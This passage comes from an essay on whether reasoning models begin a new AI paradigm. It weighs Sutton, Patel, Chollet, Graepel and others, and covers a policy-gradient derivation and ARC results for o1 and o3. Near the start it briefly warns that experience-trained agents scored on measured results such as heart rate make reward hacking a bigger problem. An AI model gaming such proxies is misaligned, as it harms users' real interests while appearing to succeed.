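Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years, act directly on their surroundings and plan in whatever terms work best, even if their reasoning doesn't resemble human thought. The agents' rewards would come from measured results instead of a human's opinion of the plan. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. This goes well beyond current reasoning models, which are trained mostly on short tasks whose answers can be checked. It also makes reward hacking a bigger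 problem, since someone has to decide which measurements stand for good health. Silver and Sutton suggest that user feedback could correct that decision over time.

In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give another reason to think that text has limits. They compare language models to the bards who improvised epics from stock characters and phrases, making every performance different. On this view, a model animates the written record of human knowledge but lacks the intelligence that produced it. Such a model could still produce a great deal of new work, since mathematicians, they write, also reach new ideas by assembling other people's insights.

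Richard Sutton said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world. Patel later replied that imitation and reinforcement learning form a continuum, and that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long.

The mathematics largely supports Patel. Suppose the model guesses the next token and receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the real next token $x^*$, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is then $p_\theta(x^*)$, the probability it gives to that token. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction that raises this average fastest:

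$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x^*) = p_\theta(x^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*)$$

Pretraining uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the right token. The reinforcement learning update for that token points in the same direction and differs only in size. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000, the reinforcement learning update is on average 100,000 times smaller, because the model almost never samples that token.

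But this equivalence holds only for a single token. Under teacher-forcing, a bad guess doesn't change what the model sees next. Sutton's objection still applies to longer episodes, where the model's own tokens determine what it sees next and it has to learn to recover from its mistakes.

Patel also argues that human data is a useful starting point, as it was for AlphaGo, even if experience eventually matters more. In language, the evidence so far favours combining human data with experience, since both R1-Zero and AlphaProof built on human text before they learned from their own attempts. These results fit Silver and Sutton's claim that experience will matter more, but don't show that a system could do without human text outside games.

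Reinforcement learning that gives one reward to a whole answer may also be a poor way to learn from experience. Dwarkesh thinks people learn more like AlphaGo Zero did, with a separate target for every move. If so, developers may need a better learning method as well as more experience.

### The shift has already happened

In 2024, OpenAI restarted its model numbering with o1, its first reasoning model, to signal a new beginning. The company reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at answer time, and that the limits on this kind of scaling "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. The argument is that a way to improve models without more text or larger networks counts as a new paradigm. It rests on real changes to the training signal and to the computation at answer time.

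These additions still depend on the old method, because RLVR needs a good base model to start from. So OpenAI's claim is stronger if "paradigm" means a new way of making progress than if it means a replacement for the old one.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles and had long doubted language models, called the results of OpenAI's o3 on them a qualitative shift in what AI could do. Each puzzle has a new rule, so he didn't expect memorised patterns to be enough. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation.

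He suggested that o3 was searching for programs written in ordinary language. For one puzzle, such a program might be "find the largest shape, remove it and colour the others blue". The model would try many chains of thought describing such programs, perhaps guided by a separate evaluator, as in AlphaGo's tree search. If he is right, o3 is much closer to what Graepel and LeCun want.

Later information cast more doubt on Chollet's explanation, which he had called speculation, than on the claim of a large improvement. OpenAI's Nat McAleese described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as a result of scaling up that training. He did not mention a tree search. In the larger test, the preview generated 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of 6, so part of the score came from repeated attempts. OpenAI had also trained the preview on most of the public practice puzzles.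 In April 2025 the released o3, a different model, scored 53% at medium effort, which was still far above GPT-4o.

The jump on ARC from 5% to 53% doesn't show how much came from new abilities and how much from more reliable use of old ones, which is also what researchers disagree about over pass@k. But a gain that large is hard to dismiss as a matter of wording. Eric Jang (2026), who later rebuilt AlphaGo, wrote that "the rocks can think now" and admitted that he was being deliberately over-exuberant. His point was how fast the systems were improving. That is a good reason to expect more from them, but fast progress doesn't require a new paradigm.

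### An extension of what came before

Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, sees much more continuity. VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* reports his view that today's language models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but that the core technology, neural networks that learn from data, has not changed. That is true, but such a broad definition would put AlphaGo, the first ChatGPT and o3 in one paradigm.

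The argument that the change is incremental is stronger in a narrower form. Reasoning models still use transformers, start from a base model and write one token at a time. Developers adopted search and reinforcement learning from older work, so they didn't need fundamentally new methods. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best evidence that these additions belong to an existing research programme, because it named both in 2019, five years before o1.

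Sutton reviewed the history of research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs, and general methods that used more computation later overtook those programs. He singled out search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Transformer summarises the lesson as the success of brute-force computation over attempts to recreate human thinking, which leaves out his emphasis on search.

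Sutton's essay is awkward for several sides. People who use it to defend larger language models have to explain why Sutton himself thinks those models rely too much on human text. Graepel can cite the essay in support of search, but his proposed record of beliefs, modelled on the scientific method, looks like the kind of built-in human thinking that Sutton warned about. Graepel could reply that people designed AlphaGo's search tree too, and that a structure should be judged by whether it keeps improving with computation. He would then have to show results in which his record of beliefs does so.

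Combining existing methods can still produce a fundamental change. Neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search both existed before AlphaGo, and combining them transformed computer Go. The extension argument is therefore much more convincing about where the methods came from than about what they can do together.

OpenAI recently gave the argument some unexpected support by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time and proposing it as a measure of AI progress, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity is calculated from the pretraining loss and measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI evidently still considers next-token prediction worth tracking, even after announcing a new way to scale. But base-model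 perplexity doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning or longer thinking, so it can't show how much of the progress comes from pretraining.

Ilya Sutskever divides the same years by how researchers make progress rather than how the models work. Transformer quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with researchers now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The release of o1, a turning point for OpenAI, therefore falls inside his age of scaling, which ends when scaling up known methods is no longer enough.

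That last step is a prediction, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Some sceptics point to how quickly people learn. A teenager in Florida needs only 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. The comparison leaves out about 16 years of seeing, moving and watching others drive, but learning to drive still takes much less data than a language model uses. This may be a reason to look for better learning methods even while scaling continues to help.

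### Facts and words

Part of the dispute is about the word "reasoning". *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* notes that researchers who study chains of thought have made little attempt to define it or to distinguish rational inference from other ways of making decisions. Graepel's definition requires an inspectable record, which rules out language models without any experiment. Duvenaud shows in reply that the definition also rules out most human thinking, which is a good reason to treat reasoning and auditability as separate questions.

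The word "intelligence" causes the same problem. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tested models on abstraction and predicting short sequences, and found that some newer models did worse than older ones. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) presents this finding alongside an amateur's use of ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem. The two results are compatible, because a model can improve at mathematics without improving on Zenil's tests.

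The word "paradigm" is used even more loosely. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* describes five interrelated paradigm shifts in AI, including the discovery that prediction can explain so much of intelligence. This makes next-token prediction part of the revolution, whereas Graepel sees it as something the revolution has to overcome.

The table separates the questions that an experiment or a disclosure could answer from those that depend on a definition.

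| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a separate judge make a language model more reliable? | Fact | The same model with and without the judge, at equal cost |
| Is a chain of thought reasoning? | Mostly word | A definition that both sides accept before testing |
| Can models trained mainly on text plan in the physical world? | Fact | New robot tasks, compared with a system like V-JEPA 2 |
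| Can experience replace human text? | Fact | A general system trained without human text |
| Is pretraining a kind of reinforcement learning? | Mostly word | The algebra is clear, so only the label is left |
| Did o3 use a guided search on ARC? | Fact | OpenAI's account of how it produced the answers |
| Did o1 begin a new paradigm? | Mostly word | Agreement on which of the four tests counts |

One critic on X told Graepel that language models already do so much that the claim they can't reason is either laughable or irrelevant. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the critic would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that they weren't there yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods instead of the architecture. This turned a dispute about words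 into one about fact, since better training of the same kind of model should close the gap if the critic is right, but not if Graepel is.
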